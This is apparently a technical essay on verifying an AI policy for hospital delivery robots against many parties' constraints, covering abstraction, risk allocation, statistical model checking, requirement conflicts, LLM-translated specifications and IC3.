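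The small cones disappear once an AI policy replaces the timetable. The policy uses the requests, the room sensors and the floor sensors to decide where the robots go, so the robots' positions depend on all of these. Every constraint depends on the positions, so each of the five cones may contain all 36 variables. Circuits have a similar problem. Dureja and colleagues report that many contain a very large group of parts that all influence one another, often including most of the registers, which store the circuit's state.

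### One shared model or one per party

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model doesn't have to be complete. The right level of detail depends on the safety specification and on where the system will be used. A more abstract model can make verification more tractable, but its predictions may be less accurate. In their example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. They don't measure the trade-off between tractability and accuracy, but their argument suggests that if the parties share a model, a single party whose requirement uses a word like "harmful" could determine how much detail everyone's check must handle.

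The alternative is to give each party a smaller model. *Basic Problems in Multi-View Modeling*, by Reineke and Tripakis, calls such models "views" and defines what makes them faithful to the full system. For safety proofs, a view must include every behaviour of the system, as far as the view's variables can describe it, and may include others. Anything that never happens in the view then never happens in the system either, so proofs on five such views all apply to the same hospital.

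Someone has to show that each view is faithful. If a view has no hidden variables, this means checking that every starting state of the detailed model corresponds to a starting state of the view, and that every step from a reachable state corresponds to a step the view allows. For example, if a robot can go from standing still to full speed in one step, the insurer's view must allow that. If the view has hidden variables, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

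Even the easier version requires finding the detailed model's reachable states, and the view was built to avoid that search. Engineers could instead check every step, including steps from unreachable states. This is safe, but it may reject a faithful view.

Comparing the views with one another is not enough. If the patients' consultants assume a corridor door is open at night and the fire officer's consultants assume it is locked, no hospital matches both views exactly. Deciding whether any system exactly matches a given set of views is PSPACE-complete. If views may include behaviours the system lacks, the question becomes trivial, because a system that does nothing is compatible with every view.

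A shared model needs validating against the real hospital only once, but searching it can take a great deal of computation. Separate models take less computation to search, but with 20 parties there are 20 models to validate. The most promising approach is probably to validate one detailed model and have a program derive the smaller ones from it, using a method that guarantees they are faithful to it.

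### Adding detail after a false alarm

One such method, localization, cuts connections in the model and lets the disconnected signals take any value at any time. The simplified model can then do everything the original can, and more. As Jevitha, Jayaraman and Sethumadhavan (2024) explain in *Runtime Verification on Abstract Finite State Models*, a property that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original, but a violation in the simplified model may be a false alarm.

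Counterexample-guided refinement uses the false alarms to decide which details to restore. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) credits the basic method to Kurshan. For the insurer's constraint, it could go like this:

1. The verifier keeps only the robots' speed and the state of the floor. The policy's speed commands can take any value.
2. It finds a run in which a robot speeds across a wet floor.
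3. It replays the run in the detailed model. There the policy slows the robot down when the floor is wet, so the alarm was false.
4. It restores the connection between the floor sensor and the speed command and checks again.

The process continues until the verifier finds a proof or a real counterexample. In this example, the requests and the lifts never enter the model even though they are in the insurer's cone. The verifier only has to check, for a single decision, whether the policy ever commands too high a speed when the sensor reads "wet", whatever its other inputs.

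Most existing tools for AI policies answer questions of this kind. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares a wide range of approaches, all but three of which examine one decision at a time without modelling the surroundings. This might be enough for the insurer, but not for the patients, whose deadline covers ten decisions and everything that happens between them. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up.

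Refinement doesn't always find the smallest sufficient model, because doing so is NP-hard. Tools use approximations instead and may restore more detail than they need. A refinement may also remove false alarms of only one length. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a technique that splits states until no false alarm with a given number of steps is left, but longer ones can remain and require further rounds.

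Several parties can share a localized model, but each may need different details restored. Dureja and colleagues localized groups of similar properties together, then split a group if its properties turned out to depend on different parts of the simplified model. Of seven benchmarks, four became faster to verify, two became slower and one stayed about the same. The hardest one fell from 2.04 hours to 0.65, while one of the easy ones rose from 26 seconds to 43 because of the additional restarts. Separate models therefore seem worthwhile mainly when verification is hard.

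For constraints that require some other run to exist, such as generalised noninterference (the privacy officer's weaker option), localization can make the check pass when it should fail. This happens when the simplified model contains a matching run that the real hospital lacks. The privacy officer's original constraint doesn't have this problem, since additional runs can only make it harder to satisfy.

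### When merging loses information

In practice, engineers often merge states that are only similar. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checks a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, built from the records of about 17,000 patients, groups their conditions into 716 clusters, each described by its averages for 47 measurements and other characteristics. Under this policy, patients in the model survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can reach there.

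That figure is exact for the model, but the policy was checked only on the clusters' averages. It might choose a different treatment for a real patient who differs from the average. Gross also bases labels on averages. A cluster is labeled as having severe organ failure if its average score is in the top quarter, so a constraint about patients with severe organ failure would miss a patient whose own score is high but whose cluster's average isn't. Gross acknowledges that clustering loses clinical detail and that the results may not carry over to real treatment.

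If engineers know how much the merged states differ, they can allow for it. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an approximate form of bisimulation, in which the transition probabilities of merged states may differ by a total of at most ε. That total counts each difference twice, because probability missing from some next states is added to others, so the chance of an on-time delivery can shift by at most ε/2 per step. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps, the shift is at most 0.005, so the probability computed from the merged model would have to be at least 0.995 to establish that the patients' requirement of 0.99 is met.

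For models learned from data, this difference has to be estimated. According to Delgrange, the abstraction error of some learned world models can be measured, but current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has explored every state. Error figures from experiments in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the training data didn't include the forklifts there. Similarly, a low average error wouldn't much reassure the hospital's fire officer, because fire alarms are rare and the model would have little data about them.

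## Probabilistic guarantees and shared simulations

Some constraints can only hold with high probability, because lifts break down and corridors fill with people whatever the policy does. When many parties write such constraints, a verifier may have to establish how likely they all are to hold in the same run. If it estimates the probabilities by simulation, it also has to establish how confident anyone can be that all the estimates are accurate at once. Having fifty parties can greatly weaken the joint guarantee, but it adds fairly little to the number of simulations needed.

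### How often everything holds at once

Suppose each of fifty wards requires that, with probability at least 0.99, all its deliveries in a shift arrive on time. One run is one shift. Let *F*ᵢ be the event that ward *i* gets something late. A shift in which three wards get something late counts once towards the probability that at least one ward does, but three times towards the sum of the wards' separate probabilities. Therefore

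P(*F*₁ or … or *F*ₙ) ≤ P(*F*₁) + … + P(*F*ₙ).

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it holds however the failures are related. If each ward's probability of failure is exactly 0.01, the sum is 0.50, so all fifty wards are satisfied in at least half of all shifts. The probability that all are satisfied is exactly 0.50 if no two wards ever fail in the same shift, about 0.605 (0.99⁵⁰) if the failures are independent, and 0.99 if the wards always fail together.

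To guarantee 0.99 for all fifty wards together, the hospital can divide the permitted risk equally among them. Each ward's constraint must then hold with probability 1 − 0.01/50 = 0.9998. If the failures were known to be independent, this figure would fall only to 0.999799. Dividing the risk this way relies on the union bound, which is much too cautious when failures have a common cause. If the only cause of delay is a lift that serves all the wards, 0.99 for each ward is enough. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) criticises the bound for ignoring correlations.

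*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) suggests replacing the union bound with sharper bounds, such as Hunter's, which subtracts the probabilities that certain pairs of constraints fail together. Hunter's bound uses 49 of the 1,225 pairs of wards, chosen to link all the wards without forming a loop. If the wards always fail together, it gives 0.50 − 49 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is the exact probability of a failure.

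On a small Markov chain, a verifier can compute the joint probability directly. If the constraints only forbid certain states, the verifier puts all the forbidden states into one set and computes the probability of reaching it, which takes no longer than for a single constraint. But if each ward's constraint needs its own monitor to track open deliveries, the monitors' sizes can multiply. For systems with continuous positions and speeds, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) points out that the exact joint probability is an integral over many variables, which gets harder to compute with each added dimension.

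### Dividing up the permitted risk

Control engineers call a requirement that may fail with a limited probability a chance constraint. An individual chance constraint limits the risk that one condition fails, and a joint one limits the risk that any of several conditions fails. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes passengers in a small automated aircraft who accept a 1% risk of missing their sightseeing stop or their destination, but only a 0.0001% risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Each limit covers many moments of the flight.

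The usual method replaces a joint constraint with individual ones whose risks add up to no more than the total allowed. Choosing those risks is called risk allocation. Each condition needs a share of the total risk for every time step, so the shares soon become tiny. With 50 conditions over 100 steps, splitting a 1% risk equally into 5,000 shares leaves 0.0002% for each.

Splitting the permitted risk into smaller shares makes the system more cautious. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg use the standard result that, with normally distributed errors, an individual chance constraint is exactly equivalent to a safety margin. If a robot's position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, it must plan to stay 23 cm from a wall when the permitted risk is 1%. The margin grows to 35 cm if that 1% is split into fifty equal shares, and to 46 cm if it is split into 5,000. In a narrow corridor, a 46 cm margin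 could leave the robot no route.

Equal shares waste risk, since a robot crossing an empty hall needs hardly any and a robot in a doorway may need a lot. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes them as simple but generally conservative, and improves on them by giving no risk to constraints that the chosen route makes irrelevant. Ono and colleagues instead let their planner adjust the shares. Adjusting them is harder when the planner also chooses how the system reacts to disturbances, because the combined problem is no longer convex and an optimiser can get stuck on a poor solution. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg avoid this by preparing a set of reaction rules in advance and letting the optimiser pick one.

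Once the policy is fixed, the verifier can skip this optimisation and add up each constraint's probability of failure. Suppose the hospital allows a total risk of 0.01 per shift. If one ward's constraint fails with probability 0.006 and four others with 0.0005 each, the sum is 0.008 and the policy passes, even though the first ward's risk is three times an equal share of 0.002. Constraints that the verifier has proved for every run add nothing to the sum, so forty parties with proved "always" constraints leave the whole allowance to the others.

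### Counting simulated runs

If the model has too many states to list, the verifier can estimate these probabilities by statistical model checking. It simulates the system many times, evaluates every constraint on every run, and counts how often each one holds. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, stress that the method only requires running the system, and that different computers can simulate different runs. The policy can be a neural network of any size, as long as it returns an output for each input.

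Let *p* be the true probability that a constraint holds and *p̂* the share of *n* independent runs in which it held. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a bad estimate:

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

With *k* constraints, the estimates are not independent, because they come from the same runs and a broken lift can count against many wards in one shift. The union bound applies anyway. The chance that at least one of the *k* estimates is off by ε or more is at most 2*k*e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this to δ and solving for *n* gives

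*n* ≥ ln(2*k*/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. These are the numbers of runs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which means that all the estimates are within one percentage point with 95% confidence:

| Constraints | Runs if all constraints share them | Runs if each constraint has its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
| 5 | 26,492 | 132,460 |
| 20 | 33,424 | 668,480 |
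| 100 | 41,471 | 4,147,100 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 | 52,984,000 |

Doubling the number of parties adds about 3,466 runs, however many parties there were before. Increasing precision adds many more, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies every run count in the table by 100.

The verifier can also estimate the joint probability from the same runs by counting those in which every constraint held and treating "all of them hold" as one more constraint. For a hundred parties, this raises the number of runs needed from 41,471 to 41,520 and requires no assumptions about how the failures are related.

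Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact distribution of the count. For one constraint it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's inequality. For a hundred constraints it needs roughly 30,000.

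Adding parties whose constraints differ only in a threshold doesn't increase the number of runs needed. Suppose a hundred parties each set a different deadline for the same delivery. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error for every possible deadline at once. Its formula is the same as Hoeffding's for a single constraint, so 18,445 runs are enough for all hundred parties.

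### Approving or rejecting a policy

An estimate that may be off by 0.01 is a poor way to check that a constraint holds with probability at least 0.99, because it can confirm this only if no run fails. If the parties only want a yes or no, the verifier can use fewer runs. It can simulate 299 runs and approve the policy only if all of them satisfy the constraint. A constraint that holds with probability below 0.99 has less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

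Adding parties doesn't require more runs here. The verifier can wrongly approve a policy only by missing a violation of some party's threshold, and that party's test misses such a violation at most 5% of the time. Legay and Delahaye state as a theorem that the chance of wrongly accepting a conjunction of requirements is at most the largest chance of wrongly accepting any one of them.

They also put the chance of wrongly rejecting a conjunction at the smallest of the individual chances, but this can't be right in general. One wrong rejection is enough to reject the conjunction, so these errors accumulate. If a hundred independent tests each reject a good policy 5% of the time, at least one will reject it 99.4% of the time. Having many parties makes it harder for a good policy to pass, unless the verifier uses more runs to make each test more reliable.

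The joint guarantee also needs few runs. If nothing goes wrong in 299 simulated shifts, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the joint probability is at least 0.99. Splitting the allowed 0.01 failure probability equally among fifty wards would instead require showing a probability of at least 0.9998 for each ward, which takes 14,978 runs without a failure. The 299-run test is strict, however, and a policy with a joint probability of 0.999 passes it only 74% of the time.

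The sequential probability ratio test tolerates a few failures. After every run, it compares how likely the results so far would be at two success probabilities, one slightly above the required threshold and one slightly below, and it stops when the evidence clearly favours one of them. It can't reliably decide whether a policy passes if the policy's true probability lies between the two. For example, if the policy delivers on time with a probability of exactly 0.99, more runs won't settle whether it meets a requirement of 0.99.

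Budde and colleagues explain that a verifier cannot soundly recompute an ordinary confidence interval after each run and stop once it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the results, so the verifier may stop when the interval is narrow only by chance. In their 2024 survey, only two of the ten tools that could choose the number of runs themselves used a provably sound method by default.

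### What tools save by sharing runs

Existing tools evaluate many constraints on the same runs. *ActivFORMS* (2019) describes a query in the tool UPPAAL SMC that monitors every expression in a list during the same *N* simulations. In *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) estimated bankruptcies and unemployment in a simulated economy for each of 400 quarters. At most 378 runs covered all of these 800 properties.

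The analysis took about 16 hours instead of 15 days because it used 20 processor cores, not because it shared runs. The 97.5% confidence intervals for the 800 estimates were not corrected for the number of estimates, so on average about 20 of them would miss the true value. For all 800 intervals to be correct at once with 97.5% confidence, the analysis would need roughly three and a half times as many runs.

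Sharing simulations saves the most time when the policy is slow to run. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) simulated a population whose members move when too few of their neighbours are like them. When one member used a language model to judge its neighbours, twenty runs of 60 steps took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At that rate, 18,445 runs would take 95 days on the same machine, and 41,471 would take 214 days. Giving each of a hundred constraints its own 41,471 runs would take more than 58 years.

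Blando and colleagues needed only twenty runs because they accepted an interval 0.1 wide and the results hardly varied. But their tool, MultiVeStA, stops when the interval looks narrow enough. Guaranteeing the same precision at a single time step with Hoeffding's inequality would take 738 runs, or nearly four days. In preliminary tests, two smaller language models sometimes got stuck and never produced a usable answer. The safe choice for a verifier is to count such runs as failures.

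Stored answers reduce these times if the same situations keep coming up. In the hospital, the policy can face only 10,000 states, and a verifier with an answer for each might as well compute the probabilities exactly. Simulation is more useful when the robots also react to camera images or free text.

### What simulation can miss

If a fire alarm goes off in one shift out of a thousand, there is a 61% chance that 500 simulated shifts include no alarm. Budde and colleagues used these numbers in an experiment where the rare outcome determined the average they were estimating, and a textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time. Hoeffding's guarantee remains valid for probabilities, but a fire officer can't use an estimate accurate to within 0.01 to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Starting the simulations at the alarm would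 make more sense, though this shows how the policy behaves in a fire and not how often fires occur.

The patients' constraint has a similar problem. It requires a probability of at least 0.99 for *every* urgent request, but counting deliveries over simulated shifts only gives an average over all requests. The verifier would have to run a separate test for each situation in which a request can arrive. Legay and Delahaye warn that when one probability requirement contains another like this, the number of samples becomes exponential in the number of tests.

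A single bad run in simulation can refute an "always" constraint, but no number of good runs can prove it. Checking the privacy officer's constraint requires comparing runs. The verifier can simulate pairs of runs that differ only in the patient's identity, but will probably miss a leak that affects one patient in ten thousand.

When a constraint has no deadline, it is unclear when to stop a run. A robot that hasn't reached the charging station after an hour may still get there. The method in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) checks each run for signs that it has entered a group of states it can never leave, at which point the outcome is usually clear. The method requires the smallest transition probability in the model. For average totals, such as the average time until a goal is reached, the theoretically safe cut-off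 can be too long to be practical. Budde and colleagues calculate that for a chain of five states, it could be more than 100 million rounds of five steps each.

A simulator also has to resolve any choice the world model leaves open. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking*, Ngo and Legay (2016) have their simulator choose among the processes that are ready to run at random, with equal probability. This adds an assumption that the original model didn't contain. Suppose cleaners may close any one of twenty corridors, and the medicine is late only if they close a particular one. Random choice gives a failure rate of 5%, but if the cleaners always close that corridor, every delivery fails. An exact verifier would use this worst case, which simulation with random choices doesn't estimate.

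### Many policies and late parties

Statistical model checking can also help choose a policy. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, generate policies at random and estimate how well each one meets every objective. They store each policy as a single 32-bit number. In each state, a hash function combines this number with the state to select an action, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

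D'Argenio and colleagues use the same runs for all of a policy's objectives and separate runs for each policy. They could use the Šidák correction for the separate runs, which are independent, but they use the union bound throughout because it is easier to handle and only slightly less efficient. With a hundred constraints, the Šidák correction would reduce the number of runs from 41,471 to 41,344. The union bound gives each estimate an error allowance of δ/(*md*) for *m* policies and *d* objectives. For a fixed policy, *m* is 1, so the correction depends only on the number of parties.

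The search can go on indefinitely, so nobody knows in advance how many estimates it will produce. One solution is to assign half the error allowance δ to the first batch of policies, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. The hospital could do the same for parties that arrive one by one. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first party would need 21,911 runs and the tenth 53,102. The tenth party could reuse the earlier runs and add only the extra ones it needs, provided the simulator had recorded everything the party's constraint refers to.

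Reusing the simulated runs is not safe if the new party has seen the results before setting its requirement. Suppose the insurer sets its speed limit just above the highest speed in those runs. The policy will then pass on them, whatever its real failure rate. The correction for *k* constraints doesn't cover this, because the insurer has in effect chosen from many possible limits. D'Argenio and colleagues face the same problem when they select the most promising policies, and they evaluate those on fresh runs.

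Their results can show that a certain compromise between the objectives is possible, but they can't rule out a better one, since the search may have missed the best policy. Each of their main experiments sampled fewer than 10,000 policies, a tiny fraction of those possible even in the hospital's model. For the same reason, sampling different behaviours of the cleaners may uncover a bad one but can't rule out a worse one.

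D'Argenio and colleagues compared their sampling method with exact tools on 40 benchmarks. In one family of models, an exact tool solved a model with two objectives and 2,560 states in one second, but didn't finish within an hour on one with six objectives and only 317 states. Sampling took between 10 seconds and 8.4 minutes on the six-objective model, and its compromises were within a factor of 1.42 of the best possible. On a model with 40.6 million states, sampling finished in under half a minute while the exact tool timed out, but the sampling results were off by a factor of at least 43. On another model, with 3,460 states, the exact tool finished in a tenth of a second and sampling didn't finish in ten minutes.

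## Redundant, empty and conflicting constraints in real requirement sets

A verifier can examine the parties' constraints before it simulates the policy or proves anything about it. A constraint may be redundant because the others already imply it, or empty because it holds only when the situation it covers never arises. Two or more constraints may also conflict, so that no policy can satisfy them all. Finding these defects early avoids some checks and can keep the hospital from relying on a proof of the wrong requirement.

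### Three defects in the hospital

Suppose the hospital's cleaners become another party and require robots to stay within the insurer's speed limit on every floor, wet or dry. Every run that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the insurer's, so the cleaners' constraint subsumes the insurer's. A policy that passes the cleaners' check doesn't need to be checked against the insurer's constraint.

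A constraint holds vacuously if its trigger never occurs. Suppose a visitors' group requires any robot in an occupied room to play a warning tone. The staff already forbid robots in occupied rooms, so a robot that obeys them would meet the visitors' requirement even without a loudspeaker. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) describes the same pattern, in which "if A then B" is vacuous alongside "not A". The insurer's constraint could also be vacuous if the builders of the world model forgot about spills, because no floor in the model would ever be wet and a robot would pass the insurer's check at any speed.

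Conflicts can be harder to see. Suppose the patients also require a robot to set off within five steps of every urgent request, and the cleaners require that no robot set off in the two steps after a spill report. Many runs satisfy both requirements. But if the robots wait four steps after a request and a spill report then comes in, a robot must set off in the fifth step and none is allowed to. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, call a set of requirements real-time inconsistent if the beginning of some run satisfies every requirement so far but cannot be continued without violating one.

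Whether any policy can satisfy both parties depends on how often spills are reported. If reports are always at least ten steps apart, sending a free robot at the first permitted step satisfies both. If reports can come every two steps, the cleaners' rule can block every step, and no policy can satisfy both.

### Which checks need the model

| Defect | Present if | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
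| Subsumption by one constraint | No run satisfies that constraint and violates this one | The two constraints |
| Subsumption by the rest of the set | No run satisfies all the others and violates this one | All the constraints |
| Vacuity within the set | No run that satisfies all the constraints contains the trigger | All the constraints |
| Vacuity in the system | No run of the system contains the trigger | This constraint, the policy and the world model |
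| Inconsistency | No run satisfies all the constraints | All the constraints |
| Real-time inconsistency | A run can satisfy everything so far and still reach a dead end | All the constraints |
| No possible policy | Every policy violates at least one constraint | All the constraints and the world model |

When a check uses only the constraints, a "run" is any conceivable sequence of states, though the solver must still be given a few background facts, such as that a robot can't be in two rooms at once. These checks are PSPACE-complete for LTL, like ordinary checking against a model. For CTL they are EXPTIME-complete, even though checking a CTL formula against a model is quick.

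To detect vacuity in the system, the verifier replaces part of a constraint and checks whether the verdict changes. In the insurer's constraint, replacing "speed is within the limit" with "false" leaves "the floor is never wet". If the policy also satisfies this stricter constraint, the speed limit did not affect the original result. The method takes one extra check per constraint, or several if the verifier tests every part.

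If a fixed policy passes every check, engineers don't need to look for conflicts, because the policy's runs satisfy all the constraints. If it fails, they can check for conflicts to decide whether to repair the policy or go back to the parties about their requirements.

### When testing for implications pays

Testing every ordered pair of 100 constraints for implication takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 tests, or two and three-quarter hours at one second per test. If the tests find three redundant constraints, each version of the policy needs three fewer checks. If a check takes an hour, this saves more time than the tests took on the first version, but if it takes a minute, it takes 55 versions to recover the testing time. The implications stay valid for every version because they don't depend on the policy or the world model. When the stronger constraint fails, though, the weaker one may still hold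 and needs its own check.

Dureja and Rozier (2019), in *Scalable Verification of Designs with Multiple Properties*, store such dependencies in a table and consult it after every check. For a family of Boeing wheel-brake designs, they report finding the dependencies between 220 properties in a few minutes, after which the verifier had to check fewer than 10% of the properties on each design. But a year earlier, they reported that the search for dependencies took about 50 minutes per design, much longer than checking the properties one by one. In another experiment, with 1,620 possible designs for an air traffic control system, the method took less total time than individual checking only after about 120 designs. A hospital with one policy and quick checks would probably lose time by searching for dependencies.

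One of Dureja and Rozier's rules is also unsafe. When every conceivable run satisfies at least one of two constraints, they treat the failure of the first as proof that the second holds. This is valid for a system with only one run, but it can fail for a system with several. Suppose one party wants the first delivery of each shift to go to ward A and another wants it to go elsewhere. A policy that starts with ward A on some shifts and ward B on others violates both constraints.

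Structural filters reduce the number of pairs to test. If two constraints share no facts, and no background fact links their vocabularies, one can imply the other only if the first is impossible or the second is always true. Testing 100 constraints for those two faults takes 200 tests. If the constraints then fall into ten groups of ten with separate vocabularies, only 900 pairs remain. Grouping constraints by cone of influence would help less here because the AI policy tends to put everything in every cone.

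The alternative is to test each constraint against all the others together, which takes 100 larger tests instead of 9,900 small ones. *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, defines redundancy this way. This approach finds redundancies that pairwise tests miss. If one party limits speed on wet floors and another limits it on dry floors, together they imply a general speed limit, although neither does alone. But if two parties submit identical constraints, each is redundant given the other, and deleting both would remove the requirement. And if some of the constraints contradict each other, together they imply everything, so every constraint outside the conflict looks redundant.

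### What engineers have found in industrial sets

The best-known figure on vacuity comes from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where Beer and colleagues wrote in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. The figure reflects one company's experience with first attempts, before engineers had repaired their properties. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that later studies found users don't consider every vacuous pass a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also take a long time to check, so users may wait for results that don't interest them.

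Langenfeld and colleagues analysed ten sets of requirements from the car-parts maker Bosch, each for one device under development. The sets came from an ongoing collaboration, not a random sample, and had between 26 and 701 requirements, 1,833 in all. Only nine requirements were vacuous, but there were 300 real-time inconsistencies. Larger sets didn't always have more conflicts, since a set of 100 requirements had 109 and the largest had none. Bosch classified 100 of the roughly 310 findings as major, although people had already reviewed the requirements several times. The rest were still unclassified, and new requirements had already superseded them.

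To keep the analysis manageable, the tool checked timed requirements for conflicts two at a time, taking all the untimed ones into account. The largest set had 545 timed requirements, which make 148,240 pairs. Simplifying the formulas settled about 90% of such tests without a search, and checking the whole set took just over four hours. The tool would miss a conflict that needs three timed requirements. Turning the original text into formulas took substantial effort, with about 5,000 observable quantities to declare, but engineers could usually formalise later changes within minutes.

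Henkel and colleagues looked for redundancy in 22 requirement sets, mostly automotive, chosen to cover different projects and the full range of available sizes. Ten were versions of the Bosch sets. In the eleven older sets, 27 of 1,913 requirements (1.4%) were redundant and 40 tests timed out. The newer sets varied much more. Three had no redundant requirements, and another had 34 among 146. In a set of 763, the tool had found 55 redundant requirements and had 242 left to test when it reached its 24-hour limit. In a set of 368 with unusually complex timing, more than half the tests were undecided after five minutes each.

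These rates may be too low for a hospital with many parties. Henkel and colleagues suspect that engineers had already removed obvious duplicates while formalising the text. The people who write one device's requirements also work towards the same product, whereas an insurer and a patients' association may never read each other's constraints. I expect more overlap and more conflict between such parties, but none of these studies tested this.

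### Constraints written by language models

Language models make it much quicker to turn a party's wishes into formulas, but the formulas can be wrong without looking wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Without further help, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated only 49 of them correctly into LTL. In one case it left out an "eventually", so the formula required a navigation system to produce its output immediately. The wrong formula implies the right one, so a verifier using it could reject a good policy but not approve a bad one. Other mistakes are more harmful. A method that first breaks each requirement into a tree of simpler parts got 88.4% right. At that rate, if errors were independent, there would be about an 8% chance of correctly translating one constraint from each of twenty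 parties.

Newer models probably do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the original text. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 published requirements for a dialysis machine, five times each, and used an SMT solver to compare the translations. For 12 requirements, they weren't all equivalent. Two of these requirements gave different thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, but didn't specify which applied at exactly 200. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until its translations agreed. Agreement doesn't prove the reading is the intended one, since a model can make the same mistake in all five translations.

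The same study found that the translated set was consistent and had two redundant requirements. It found no vacuous requirements among the 39 that had a trigger, but Hall and Eiers counted a requirement as vacuous only if background facts ruled out its trigger. Both redundant requirements would be vacuous under Post and colleagues' definition, because each had a trigger that another requirement ruled out.

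Consistency checks are a poor way to catch wrong constraints. Hall and Eiers introduced one error in each of the 64 requirements, and every altered set remained consistent, even when the error reversed the response to dangerously cool dialysis fluid. Comparing each altered formula with the original revealed 63 of the errors, but a hospital formalising its constraints for the first time has no correct original to compare with.

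Another test is to plant faults in the system and see whether the constraints catch them. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, did this for circuit properties written by GPT-5.4, and had the model strengthen properties that missed too many faults. On six of seven designs, the best set of properties caught at least 90% of the usable faults. On a memory controller, the best set caught only 36.8%, partly because some faults had no visible effect within the cycles the proof covered. In the hospital, engineers could make the policy speed on wet floors and see whether the insurer's check fails. Testing 20 faulty policies against five constraints would take 100 more checks.

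### Why keep a redundant constraint

One of the redundant dialysis requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below its lower limit while treatment is starting. It is redundant because another requirement states that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The solver assumes this is true, but the pressure in a real machine can still fall below the limit, so deleting the alarm requirement would be dangerous. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review a requirement, not as sufficient reason to delete it.

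Henkel and colleagues note that some redundancy is deliberate, because regulations require it or because stakeholders want to know that the specification covers their demands. In the hospital, the insurer doesn't control the cleaners' constraint. If the hospital deletes the insurer's constraint as redundant and the cleaners later withdraw theirs, nothing limits speed on wet floors. The verifier can avoid this without an extra check of the policy by keeping the insurer's constraint on the list and recording that it holds because the cleaners' does. If the cleaners then change or withdraw theirs, the verifier knows that the insurer's needs a new proof.

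## Benchmark experiments on joint, separate and grouped checking

Once the parties have agreed on their constraints, the verifier must choose whether to check them jointly, separately or in groups. The verifier can't determine by logic alone which option takes the least work, because the proofs may overlap. In experiments on hardware designs and Linux drivers, the fastest option differed from system to system.

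### How IC3 learns clauses

Most of the hardware experiments use IC3, an algorithm that proves "always" constraints about systems with too many states to list. *Predicting Lemmas in Generalization of IC3* (Su, Yang and Ci, 2024) describes it as a primary engine of many leading verifiers. According to *SecIC3* (2026), an IC3 tool won both the bit-level and word-level tracks of the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition.

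IC3 builds an inductive invariant by starting from the constraint and adding clauses, which are simple conditions joined by "or". For the hospital's fire officer, it could go like this:

1. IC3 looks for a state in which no exit is blocked but one could be a step later. It finds a robot at full speed next to an exit, carrying insulin at night.
2. It tries to show that the policy never reaches this state. If it can't do so at once, it works backwards through the states that lead there.
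3. Having excluded the state, it drops details to exclude similar states too. The insulin and the time of day don't matter, so it learns the clause "the robot is not at full speed, or it is not next to an exit".
4. It repeats this until the constraint and the clauses together are inductive, or until it finds a real run that ends with a blocked exit.

IC3 tracks its progress by keeping one set of clauses for the states reachable within one step, another for those reachable within two steps, and so on. Su and colleagues say the third step above takes the most time.

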